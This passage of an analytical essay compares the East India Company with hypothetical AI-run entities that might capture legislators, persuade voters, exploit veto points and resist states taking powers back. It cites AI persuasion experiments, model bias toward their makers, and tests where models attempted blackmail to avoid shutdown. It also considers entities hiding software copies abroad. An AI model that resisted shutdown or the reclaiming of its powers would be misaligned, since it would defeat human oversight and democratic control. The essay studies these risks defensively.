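| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It may have helped them a little, but they still lost to the AI. No individual persuader reliably beat the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

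The researchers think AI wins by supplying more information. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very closely. The restriction changed speed, length and content together, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims. The study also does not explain why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a given person cares about.

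Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also ran a fundraising experiment in which participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign that used AI in this way would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before an election or a vote.

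The setting also favoured the AI in some ways. The platform stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaign would use. Participants were also paid for the conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

### Accuracy and earlier experiments

The idea that information drives persuasion came from a larger study a year earlier, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 models talked to almost 77,000 British adults about 707 issues. Models told to rely on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than half a point on average. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

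An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of human professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as mostly accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to rely on information, compared with 78% otherwise. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

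In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. This matters more for a campaign aimed at voters than for one aimed at legislators, because an AI-run entity might never talk to the same voter twice but could lose its access to a committee's staff if it were caught in a false statement.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) describes experiments on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. These voters already knew a great deal about both candidates, so the chatbot probably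 had less to tell them.

Chatbots have also improved relative to campaign advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI model was no more persuasive than a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models were more persuasive than a similar video in an experiment that began in August 2025. An advertisement can still reach people who would never agree to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

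### Lawmakers' own use of AI

Experiments on legislators are rare, and the best known is now out of date. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner used GPT-3, a model released two years before ChatGPT, to write letters on six policy issues. They sent these, along with letters by students, to about 7,000 state legislators. In an article for Brookings, they reported that the response rate was only two percentage points lower for the AI's letters than for the students', and that there was no gap on three of the issues. A reply suggests that an office took the letter for a constituent's, but it does not show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

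Many lawmakers and their staff now ask AI for advice. In a survey reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% of US federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Six in ten used it every day, most often for background research or for writing and editing. These figures may not hold for Congress alone, because the 2,060 respondents also included federal agency officials and "key opinion formers", according to *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) by Penta Group, the consultancy that ran the survey.

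Congress has reason to want help from AI. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, while its committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that both chambers allow staff to use several chatbots. House rules forbid staff to let AI finalise legislation or to give it constituents' personal information, but nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone punished for breaking the rules. One Republican aide used Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments, and his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for research, speeches, constituents' emails and writing bills.

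Parliaments elsewhere show a similar trend. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program to recognise AI writing and ran it on written statements to the British Parliament. It flagged at least one paragraph in 2.4% of the statements from 2021 and 15.5% of those from the first four months of 2026. Hardly anyone in Parliament could have used AI to write statements in 2021, so the 2021 figure roughly indicates how often the program flags human writing by mistake. For motions by Swedish members, the flagged share rose from 1.0% to 9.4% between the 2021–22 and 2025–26 sessions. None of the texts in either country disclosed the use of AI.

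There is little sign so far that AI persuasion has changed the law. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the current and previous Congresses through detection software. A quarter of the documents that members had recently submitted to the Record were AI-generated, but many of these were congratulations and other ceremonial remarks. About 3% of floor speeches were largely written by AI. Within each party, the AI-written texts were more socially progressive than the rest, but Decker found no such difference in substantive bills. This is an early analysis in a blog post, and he has already had to withdraw another of its findings. It also measured how conservative or liberal a bill was, so it could have missed a narrow clause that helped one company.

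Human experts still catch some of the AI's mistakes, but not when a lawmaker asks a chatbot directly for a summary. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes lawyers who struggle to keep up with drafts that staff and outside groups produce with chatbots. When the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, tested AI on summaries of bills, less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

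It is harder to find out how chatbots affect what politicians think. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, notes that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often spends an hour or two a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. The group also tested questions that officials might ask. In one test, the model reversed its answer about which policy the evidence best supported when the prompt named a politician from a different party as the audience. The group ran only a few tests, and other changes of name made no difference.

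In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from what they had first been inclined to do. Making the AI more sycophantic, meaning more eager to please, weakened this effect. If legislators respond in the same way, a chatbot's advice could change their minds rather than just reinforce their existing opinions, and it would matter a great deal whether the advice was slanted.

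### Loyalty to the maker

Finke and Casper reported in *Corporate Loyalty* (September 2026) that some AI models play down their makers' controversies. They tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, asking about the stories in 25 ways, such as how a story reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models scored how favourable the answers were.

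Finke and Casper measured how much more favourable a company's models were about its own stories than about other companies' stories, after adjusting for how models in general treated each story. This method accounts for some scandals being worse than others and some models being more favourable about everything. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that the models were always completely favourable to their maker and completely unfavourable to everyone else.

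xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. All four results were far too large to be due to chance. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. In each of the four companies with a bias, the newest model was the least biased. This may be a real improvement, but newer models are also better at recognising a test and might behave differently in ordinary use.

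The study does not show why the bias exists. A company could have trained it in deliberately or produced it by accident, for example by training a model on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider that a model might have developed the bias without anyone directly causing it. They scored the models' answers but did not test whether anybody believed them. Some favourable answers may also have been right, since not every negative story is fair. Above all, they asked about news stories rather than bills, so we don't know whether the same models would slant a summary of an AI law. All seven companies are also run by people, so a model's bias toward OpenAI, for example, would help an AI-run entity only if its interests matched OpenAI's.

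Even so, a slanted tool could influence a legislature in ways that an open lobbyist could not. When a lobbyist from an AI company visits an office, the staff know who is paying her and can ask a rival or a critic for the other side. A chatbot's summary looks like a neutral answer to a question the staffer chose to ask. Opponents never see it, so they cannot reply, and hundreds of offices may receive the same slant. Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure the bias, so a staffer who read a few would be very unlikely to notice it.

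In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that a chatbot was trying to persuade people made it less persuasive. Labeling a message only as AI-generated does not seem to have this effect, according to earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. These findings suggest that legislatures should ask for disclosure of the interests a tool serves as well as its use.

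Legislators who rely on advice with a hidden slant, and would have decided differently without it, are much closer to being captured than legislators openly persuaded on the merits, who have not been captured.

### From opinions to votes

An AI system can change voters' minds about a bill without changing how their representatives vote. To influence that vote, voters have to care enough to write to their representative or change their own vote, and do so before the effect of the conversation fades. An AI system could talk to a million voters at once for very little money, but each would have to spend a quarter of an hour on the conversation, whereas a passer-by in 1783 could take in the Company's print of Fox as Samson in a few seconds. Legislators also receive so many messages that another wave may make little impression, particularly if they suspect that a company organised it.

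Persuading lawmakers directly avoids these problems but runs into party discipline. British members of Parliament usually vote as their party's whips, who manage its votes, tell them to, even for a government bill they have become convinced is bad. In America, donors and primary voters may punish a member who breaks with the party. A new opinion is most likely to change a member's vote on a minor issue, where leaders leave members free to decide, and most likely to change the result when the vote is very close, as it was when Pitt's bill was defeated in January 1784.

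Rivals can use the same tools. The large experiments tested one persuader at a time, but a legislator would hear from several on a contested bill, and their efforts might largely cancel out. Equal access is plausible, because in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o. But according to the 2026 study, equal access would still leave power with the companies that supply the models, since they could decide which positions their models would argue for. This power would benefit an AI company more than an AI-run entity that rents its model from one.

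Many lawmakers also distrust AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 where members of both parties shared their fears about it. In the Penta Group survey, 51% of respondents put AI among the three areas most in need of new federal regulation, well ahead of any other subject. An AI-run entity that openly asked to keep its powers would therefore have difficulty persuading them. Their distrust does not seem to stop them from using chatbots, since most respondents in the same survey did so daily.

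Legislators who specialise in a subject may be harder to persuade than the public, though perhaps not by much. In the 2026 experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. The more knowledgeable participants were still members of the public, however, and few of them are likely to have known as much as a committee chairman.

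Reliance on a single adviser could make AI influence stronger. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 people made forecasts with AI help. When two AI systems advised them, they gave weight to both and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. The experiment was small and did not concern politics, but it fits the common-sense view that a second adviser limits the influence of the first. Hulse would have less protection if she used one model for all her work, because she has no full-time staff to disagree with it. Members of Congress can turn to the Congressional Research Service, whose director, at a hearing recorded by the Committee on House Administration, advised them to "go to CRS first."

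Repeated contact may matter even more, and its effects are the biggest gap in the evidence. A lobbyist might see a legislator a few times a year, but a legislator who uses a chatbot as Wildberger does would spend hundreds of hours with it. A small slant could build up over that time, or the legislator could learn to recognise and allow for it. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

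A biased tool could also affect a law without changing anyone's vote. If it left a company's best-informed critic off a list of suggested witnesses, or described a loophole as a technical correction, members could vote as their parties and constituents wanted and still pass a law that suited the company.

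## Whether captured lawmakers could stop a state from taking powers back

An AI-run entity that held a public power could often keep it by blocking any law that would take it back. Blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one, because opponents can stop a bill at any one veto point. Fox's India Bill, for example, passed the Commons easily but failed in the Lords.

### The cost of blocking a law

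Suppose a bill has to clear several veto points, numbered 1 to k. Let b be the least an opponent would have to spend to stop the bill at a given point, and p the least its supporters would have to spend to get it through. Spending includes favours, staff time and persuasion as well as money. The opponent can choose the cheapest point, but the supporters have to pay at all of them:

Cost of blocking = the smallest of b₁, b₂, …, bₖ

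Cost of passing = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

An extra veto point can therefore make blocking a bill cheaper but never more expensive. Adding the cost of winning each chamber overstates the cost of passing a bill if a single favour, for example to a party leader, wins votes in both.

In the United States, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a final vote, so 41 senators can block a bill by filibuster. The president can veto a bill that passes, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override the veto, so 34 senators can uphold it if everyone votes. A hypothetical bill to reclaim a power from an AI-run entity starts with the support of the president, 250 of the 435 representatives and 65 senators.

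| Way to block the bill | Opponents needed | Opponents at the start | Still to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote it down in the House | 218 representatives | 185 | 33 |
| Filibuster it in the Senate | 41 senators | 35 | 6 |
| Veto it and uphold the veto | The president and 34 senators | 35 senators | The president |

The easiest way to block the bill depends on how many people must be won over and how much effort each one takes. If winning over a representative takes 1 unit of effort, a senator 3 and the president 25, blocking the bill takes 33 units in the House, 18 by filibuster and 25 by veto, so the filibuster is easiest.

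The actual seat numbers in the next Congress will also help anyone trying to block a bill. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so a bill that all of them support will still need four more votes to reach 60. The party could end the filibuster by a simple majority, but its senators disagree about whether to. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that even a sweeping change to the filibuster might achieve nothing until 2029, because President Trump could veto the bills it let through. Budget measures need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Congress might be able to cut off an entity's public money without 60 votes, though it would still need the president's agreement.

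### When both sides make offers

These calculations assume that only the bill's opponents buy votes. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) modelled a contest in which both sides pay. A lobby that wants a new law makes offers to legislators. A lobby that prefers the status quo sees these offers and makes its own, and then the legislators vote. Each lobby pays only for the votes it gets.

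In a simple example, three legislators with no views of their own decide by majority, and a defender of the status quo has $100 to spend on their votes. If the reformers pay only two legislators, the defender needs to win back just one, so the reformers must offer each $100, or $200 in total. If they pay all three, the defender has to win back two, so $50 each, or $150 in total, is enough to stop him. It is therefore cheaper for the reformers to buy a larger majority than they need. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) identified a mistake in the model's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest, but this example does not depend on it.

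The reformers had to spend 1.5 times what the defender was willing to spend. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2009), in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying*, call this ratio the hurdle factor, a term they take from Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson. For a single chamber whose members have equal votes, it is the number of members divided by the number needed to block. The factor is about 2.0 for the US House (435 divided by 218) and 2.4 for the Senate with the filibuster (100 divided by 41).

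The reformers have to protect both chambers, so the factors for the two chambers add up. They must also protect the president, but this costs less because a veto stands only if enough members of Congress uphold it. Buying the 146 representatives needed to uphold a veto would already take 67% of the defender's budget, so the reformers only have to make the president cost the other 33%. In total, the reformers need about 4.8 times the defender's budget. In this simplified model, an AI-run entity willing to spend $100 million could hold off reformers who have more than $470 million. Ending the filibuster would lower the ratio only to about 4.3.

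Legislators may have their own reasons to keep such obstacles. In the model Myerson and Diermeier (1999) present in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, a second chamber and a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to create more hurdles inside itself, because these raise the total that lobbies offer its members.

Legislators also have their own opinions, and Le Breton and colleagues studied the case where they all prefer the reform. In the example with three legislators, if each would want at least 17 cents to give up a dollar of public benefit, the reformers need to outspend the defender by a ratio of only 1.33. Public spirit helps less than one might expect, because even a legislator who cares about the result has no reason to refuse a payment if the bill will fail anyway. A defender can exploit this by paying one more legislator than necessary,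 so that no single vote decides the outcome.

The weakest assumption is that the defender always moves last. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) sets out the dispute over it. Groseclose and Snyder defended the assumption by arguing that a bill has to beat the status quo, and that its opponents can counterattack for as long as its supporters have to hold a coalition together. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected that nothing stops both groups from approaching legislators at the same time. Le Breton and colleagues describe another model, in which both lobbies can keep raising their offers. Moving last is then no longer an advantage, and if money is limited, the lobby with the larger budget wins, after adjusting for what legislators already prefer.

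Fehrler and Schneider tested the original model in an experiment where people played the two lobbies and a fixed rule determined how seven legislators voted. The players bought oversized majorities, as the model predicts, but its predictions of how many legislators they would pay, and how much, were not very accurate. Its predictions were also less accurate when both lobbies moved at once. These results are a reason not to use the figure of 4.8 as an estimate of what a real campaign would cost. The blocker's basic advantage is much more certain because it comes from the rules of Congress.

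### Powers that expire

The state gains the advantage if the entity's power expires on a fixed date, because the entity then has to win over the House, 60 senators and the president to renew it. Any 41 senators, enough to protect a permanent power from repeal, could end this one by blocking its renewal. In the same model, the entity would need more than $470 million to beat an opponent with $100 million.

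The Company faced this problem whenever its charter was about to expire, yet it won renewals in 1793, 1813 and 1833. Ministers controlled most of the veto points and usually wanted a renewal themselves, so the Company did not have to buy support at each one. If the charter had lapsed, ministers would have had to find another government for India and replace the profits of the China trade.

But the Company had to bargain for these renewals as its charter neared expiry, and it lost its monopoly of the Indian trade in 1813 and all its trade in 1833. Expiry therefore works best if the state can manage without the company or entity that holds the powers. If an AI-run entity processed a country's welfare payments and no official still knew how, legislators would probably renew its contract at the last minute, however much they disliked it. A state that wanted a real choice would have to keep some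 trained staff and a working alternative, which costs money every year.

The entity would also have a strong incentive to get the expiry date removed. That would take a new law, which the entity would have to get past every veto point, but only once. After that, its opponents would have to pass a law of their own to take the powers back.

### The argument for AI-run entities

The argument that AI-run entities could prevent reclamation in this way needs five premises:

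1. The entity would act to keep its powers.
2. It would have a usable channel to lawmakers.
3. It could move the few people who decide the outcome.
4. Nobody would oppose it with equal force.
5. The state could not act without a new law.

All five have to hold. If each were 80% likely and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 33%. But they are probably not independent, because a very rich entity would find it easier both to reach lawmakers and to outspend its opponents.

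An AI-run entity could resist losing its powers even if it had no feelings or survival instinct, because almost any goal that requires money or computers is easier to achieve if nobody takes them away. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. Competition could also favour resistance, because entities that defended their powers would tend to outlast those that gave them up.

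However, people could train an AI system to hand back its powers when a lawful authority asks. Experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour are also weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary business. *How to Count AIs* argues that giving AI systems a legal way to acquire property would make them less likely to break the law, because they would have more to lose. That is plausible, but it offers little protection here because lobbying to keep powers is legal. An entity's human owners might also resist to protect their dividends, even if the AI system would hand the powers back.

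### Reaching the people who decide

The premise that AI-run entities would have a channel to lawmakers is probably the easiest to accept. American companies can already fund super PACs, hire lobbyists and comment on rules, and few of the laws governing these activities depend on who or what runs the company. AI-run entities could also try to persuade voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In their own experiments, AI beat human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The main objection is that a channel to lawmakers may not give these entities influence over them. Donors can get meetings more easily than other people, but most studies have not found that donations change lawmakers' votes.

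It is much less certain that an entity could persuade the people who decide the outcome. For the imaginary bill above, it would need to persuade only six senators. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began further from the position it was arguing for and 3.7 points among those who began closer. Part of this difference may exist because people who already agree have less room to move. Still, an entity that had to convert opponents to block a bill would want this kind of advantage.

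But these would be the most closely watched senators in the country, with their parties, reporters and rival lobbies all asking how they meant to vote. The bill's supporters could also build a larger majority, as Groseclose and Snyder predict. If 75 senators were in favour, the entity would have to get 16 of them to switch sides.

Captured lawmakers could also prevent a vote, which would attract less attention. A committee chairman can delay a bill until next year without having to explain why, and his decision does not appear in a division list. The Company's directors escaped the examination law of 1833 in a similarly quiet way.

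### What the Company had and AI systems lack

The Company had directors, nabobs and their cousins in the Commons, but no AI system can sit or vote in a legislature. An AI system also has no family, so while a nabob's brother might defend the Company out of loyalty or to help his own son's career, an AI-run entity would have to give people other reasons to support it.

A business run by AI systems could hire legislators' relatives or former staff, as ordinary companies do. But it would have fewer jobs to offer than the East India Company, because it would need far fewer people. The Company's patronage came from its need for hundreds of new civil servants and soldiers every year. The AI-run business's natural allies would be its owners, its suppliers, the owners of its data centers, and anyone who depended on its services.

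AI systems might make up for this by acting together better than the Company's friends did. East India members of the Commons split 29 to 25 over Fox's bill, counting only those whose position is known. Each had his own patron, party and prospects. A thousand copies of the same AI model have none of these, and could follow one plan in Congress and all 50 state legislatures at once.

But copies do not always share a purpose. *How to Count AIs* points out that a cluster of AI systems may have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture. It predicts that the systems in charge of a company will come to share goals, because each has reason to keep the company's resources away from systems that want something else. If this is right, an AI-run entity would be more united than the East India Company, where the Indian interest and the City and Shipping interest competed for control. Shared goals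 within one entity would not unite it with other entities, though.

Using many copies of the same AI could also be a weakness. If reporters caught one copy sending a false statement to a committee, legislators everywhere might stop trusting the other copies. The Company's supporters had separate reputations, so one man's disgrace did less harm to the rest.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best support for the premise that nobody would oppose AI-run entities with equal force. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system plotting to take over. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter even more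 than elections, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

If AI did most of the work, a state could raise most of its taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their people. Firms would use their growing wealth to influence policy, and the policies would make them richer. Politicians would still make the formal decisions, but might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

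A government that relied on AI-run entities for much of its revenue would be less willing, as well as less able, to take powers back from them. It would hesitate to break them up, much as ministers hesitated to act against the Company while it was paying the government after 1767.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and the condition they consider most important has not yet been met. By their figures, workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, so most states still have good reason to care about people who work and pay taxes.

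In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, they leave out organised opposition and treat people as onlookers. His examples of opposition include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who won rules on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. Skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also doubts that the loss of control would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

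Resistance is likely, but Jedlička's examples do not show that it would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The outport merchants did much better against the Company because they had money, an office in London and a clear idea of the trade they wanted for themselves. His point about different countries is more reassuring for the world than for any one state, because voters whose legislature is captured gain little if another country's is not.

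Jedlička also expects AI to create its own defenders. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI entrepreneurs and people whose jobs depend on AI firms, their suppliers and their infrastructure. This bloc is the closest modern equivalent of the East India interest, and unlike AI systems, its members could vote and stand for office. He thinks people harmed by AI might form an opposing bloc. The number of people who share in AI's profits would probably determine which bloc wins more support in a legislature.

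### Rivals and public opinion

AI-run entities would also have to compete with one another. *How to Count AIs* argues that entities that profited from trade would have reason to restrain any that threatened the legal order. Human-run AI companies already disagree about regulation, as the spending on both sides of the Bores primary showed.

Competitors may want to weaken a particular entity but hope to take its power themselves rather than see it return to the state. After the outport merchants broke the Company's monopoly, they used their influence to keep Indian cloth out of Britain. A general law that allowed officials to reclaim powers from any AI-run entity would threaten all such entities, and they could well unite against it. Rivalry therefore protects better against one dominant entity than against the group as a whole.

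Public opinion is a more serious obstacle to captured lawmakers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from the polling organisation AP-NORC, reported in October that 64% of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. If a senator openly voted to let an AI-run entity keep its powers, his next opponent could easily use the vote against him in campaign advertisements.

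However, voters who want slower AI development may not follow a bill on how officials can freeze a company's accounts. Much of the British public disliked the Company as a monopolist by 1831, but it still governed India until 1858. Public hostility is most useful against an entity that has to defend itself in public, so an AI-run entity would try to settle the matter in a committee or with a regulator. Its opponents would do better to force a recorded vote.

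### Acting without a new law

A captured legislature cannot stop a state from taking powers back if the executive already has the authority to do so. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what technology can go abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department did not need a new law from Congress. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's new power over AI models as a licensing system in practice.

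This is good evidence that a state would not always need a new law to take powers back. If officials already had the authority, an AI-run entity that wanted to stop them would need a new law instead. It would have to get Congress to repeal or limit that authority, and opponents could block the bill at any veto point. So before AI-run entities have much money or many allies, legislatures that worry about capture could give officials the authority to take powers back.

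The June order leaves open whether an AI-run entity would obey a similar order. Anthropic has human directors who are accountable for it, and it ran the models itself. An AI-run entity might have no such directors, and it might keep copies of its software on rented computers in several countries, including some where the officials could not reach them.

The order also took products off the market for less than three weeks, so it did not test a permanent removal. It did not take back a public function that the government relied on every day. Export controls might not apply to an entity that served only American customers, and a court could decide that officials had used the law for a purpose Congress never intended.

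Finally, officials have to be willing to use their authority. The executive both imposed and lifted the restriction on Anthropic, so an entity threatened with a similar order could try to influence only a few people in one department. In 1784 the Board of Control had the legal power to investigate the Arcot debts, but it chose to pay them instead.
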